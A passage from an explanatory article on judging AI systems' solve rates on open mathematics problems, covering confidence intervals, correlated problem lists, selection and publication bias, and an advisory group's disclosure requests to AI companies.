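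| OpenAI's October release | total only | average for successes | prompts for ten results only | depends on the problem | no |
| OpenAI's ten results of August | no | successes only | no | depends on the problem | no |

Adamczewski and Bloom argue that a controlled benchmark deals with every issue except prior literature, and that using open problems deals with prior literature too. The first claim is convincing, but the second is true only of complete solutions. They also acknowledge that even famously difficult problems may be solved by a small adjustment that everyone had missed.

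First Proof handles prior literature better because its referees can recognise borrowed arguments, as they did with the Möbius band proofs. Its results are also the only ones Tao singles out when he discusses the evidence.

A controlled test can also be narrow. Epoch AI cautions that the Erdős benchmark does not sample all fields of mathematics. It expects scores to rise with general mathematical ability, but says this inference "is not airtight".

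### How precise is 2 out of 68?

A solve rate from a short list could have come out quite differently by luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. If a system solves x problems out of n, one standard method keeps every rate p for which

|x/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 2 out of 68, the confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 10%. A system with a true solve rate of 10% would solve 6.8 of the 68 problems on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. A score of 2 is just under two standard deviations below that average, so a true rate of 10% is barely compatible with it.

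| Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 68 | 0% | 0% to 5% |
| 2 of 68 | 3% | 0.8% to 10% |
| 147 of 492 | 30% | 26% to 34% |
| 44 of 100 | 44% | 35% to 54% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |

The intervals for 0 of 68 and 2 of 68 overlap heavily, and those for First Proof's 70% and the 44% on the sequence conjectures also overlap. But the gap between 3% on Bloom's list and 30% on the sequence list is far too large to be due to chance.

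These intervals treat each list as a random sample from a large pool of similar problems. Bloom did not choose his 68 conjectures that way, so the 0.8% to 10% interval applies to a hypothetical pool of conjectures like them. Astra's score on a second run at the same 68 is easier to predict. Judging by Epoch AI's repeated attempts, it would probably solve about two again under the same rules.

Related problems make a list less informative than its length suggests. Suppose the problems come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the system always solves all of a group or none of it. Then n problems carry about as much information as

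n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones.

Counting related conjectures as one problem barely widens the interval for Bloom's list. Merging the seven Sidon conjectures, the three Hadwiger–Nelson conjectures and the two parts of problem 713 into one problem each would leave 59 problems, and the interval for 2 out of 59 is about 0.9% to 12%.

The sequence conjectures may overlap more. The 492 conjectures concern only 444 sequences, and one mathematician proposed 37% of them. The four most expensive resolutions that Adamczewski lists all prove conjectures by another prolific contributor, Peter Bala, about the remainders when a sequence's terms are divided by powers of a prime. A model that finds a method for one may be able to reuse it on the next. If the conjectures came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3, the 492 would provide as much information as about 224 independent ones, and the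 interval would widen from 26–34% to 24–36%, still well above AlphaProof Nexus's 9%.

### Choosing problems before and after the results

Testing more problems doesn't correct for a biased selection. If problems are selected before the test, the solve rate can still be accurate, but it describes only the selected problems. For example, Gemini chose the sequence conjectures partly for their suitability for automated proving. Opus 4.8's rate on all 2,649 original candidates would be under 6% if it could resolve none of the conjectures outside the final list, and about 30% if the selection had made no difference. The true figure is probably in between, and readers can work out this range because the selection is public.

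Choosing which problems to report after seeing the results is much worse, because it can produce a high solve rate by luck alone. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of solving any problem, and is tested on 200 problems spread evenly over ten fields. It should solve about two of the 20 problems in each field, but there is a 76% chance that it will solve at least four in at least one field. A company that reported only its best field could then quote a solve rate of 20% or more, even if every proof and number were correct.

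Published papers are selected for success in a similar way. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) surveyed 32,944 mathematics papers that appeared between March and August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had contributed to the research itself. These papers dealt with 717 named open problems, 71% of which a language model labelled as fully resolved based on the authors' descriptions.

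Jin and colleagues use the figure to describe how mathematicians are adopting AI, and it is useful for that purpose. It would be very misleading as a solve rate, because people seldom write papers about problems they made no progress on. If a mathematician tried 100 problems with AI, solved five, and wrote about those five and two others, the solve rate in such a survey would be 71% instead of the true 5%.

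The published papers also contain more proofs than disproofs (329 to 181), whereas the models in the OpenConjecture experiment produced more counterexamples than proofs (70 to 55). One likely reason is that few people would write a paper just to show that a carelessly worded conjecture fails in a trivial case, such as a graph with one point.

### What mathematicians asked the companies to disclose

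On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, but they and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study. Its nine unpaid members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten.

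AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. In its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026), it asks companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result, and to explain how they came to use AI on that problem. It also asks any company that releases many results at once to say how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models tried and failed to solve.

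The 9% solve rate is a fair summary if the roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI published no result were about as hard as the 372 in its release. If most of them were much harder, 9% understates what the model can do on problems like those 372.

OpenAI's October release, a week later, followed only some of this advice. OpenAI did not name the system, calling it an "internal frontier model". AGMAI had also asked for a repository that no AI company controls, but OpenAI used its own GitHub page and said it was looking into community-hosted alternatives.

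OpenAI declined the group's broadest request, which was to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, but said it was working to release the model responsibly.

The request makes it harder to follow what AI can do. In First Proof's first round, unreleased systems apparently did far better than public ones, and without those entries outsiders would have underestimated the technology. But nobody outside a company can rerun a test on a model they can't use, so they have to trust the company's count of failures. Full disclosure of attempts, prompts and costs would partly solve that problem, even if private testing continues. Rerunning the test once the model is released would solve more of it, provided the model had not since trained on the published solutions.

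### What a reader needs to know

To interpret a solve rate on open problems, a reader needs to know:

- who chose the problems, how they chose them, and whether they did so before seeing any results;
- how many problems the system attempted, including any that the testers later dropped;
- which version of which model ran, with what tools and what human help;
- the budget and number of attempts for each problem, with the cost of failures included;
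- who or what checked the answers, and whether partial solutions, literal readings and already published results counted;
- the dates of the test and of the model's training cutoff.
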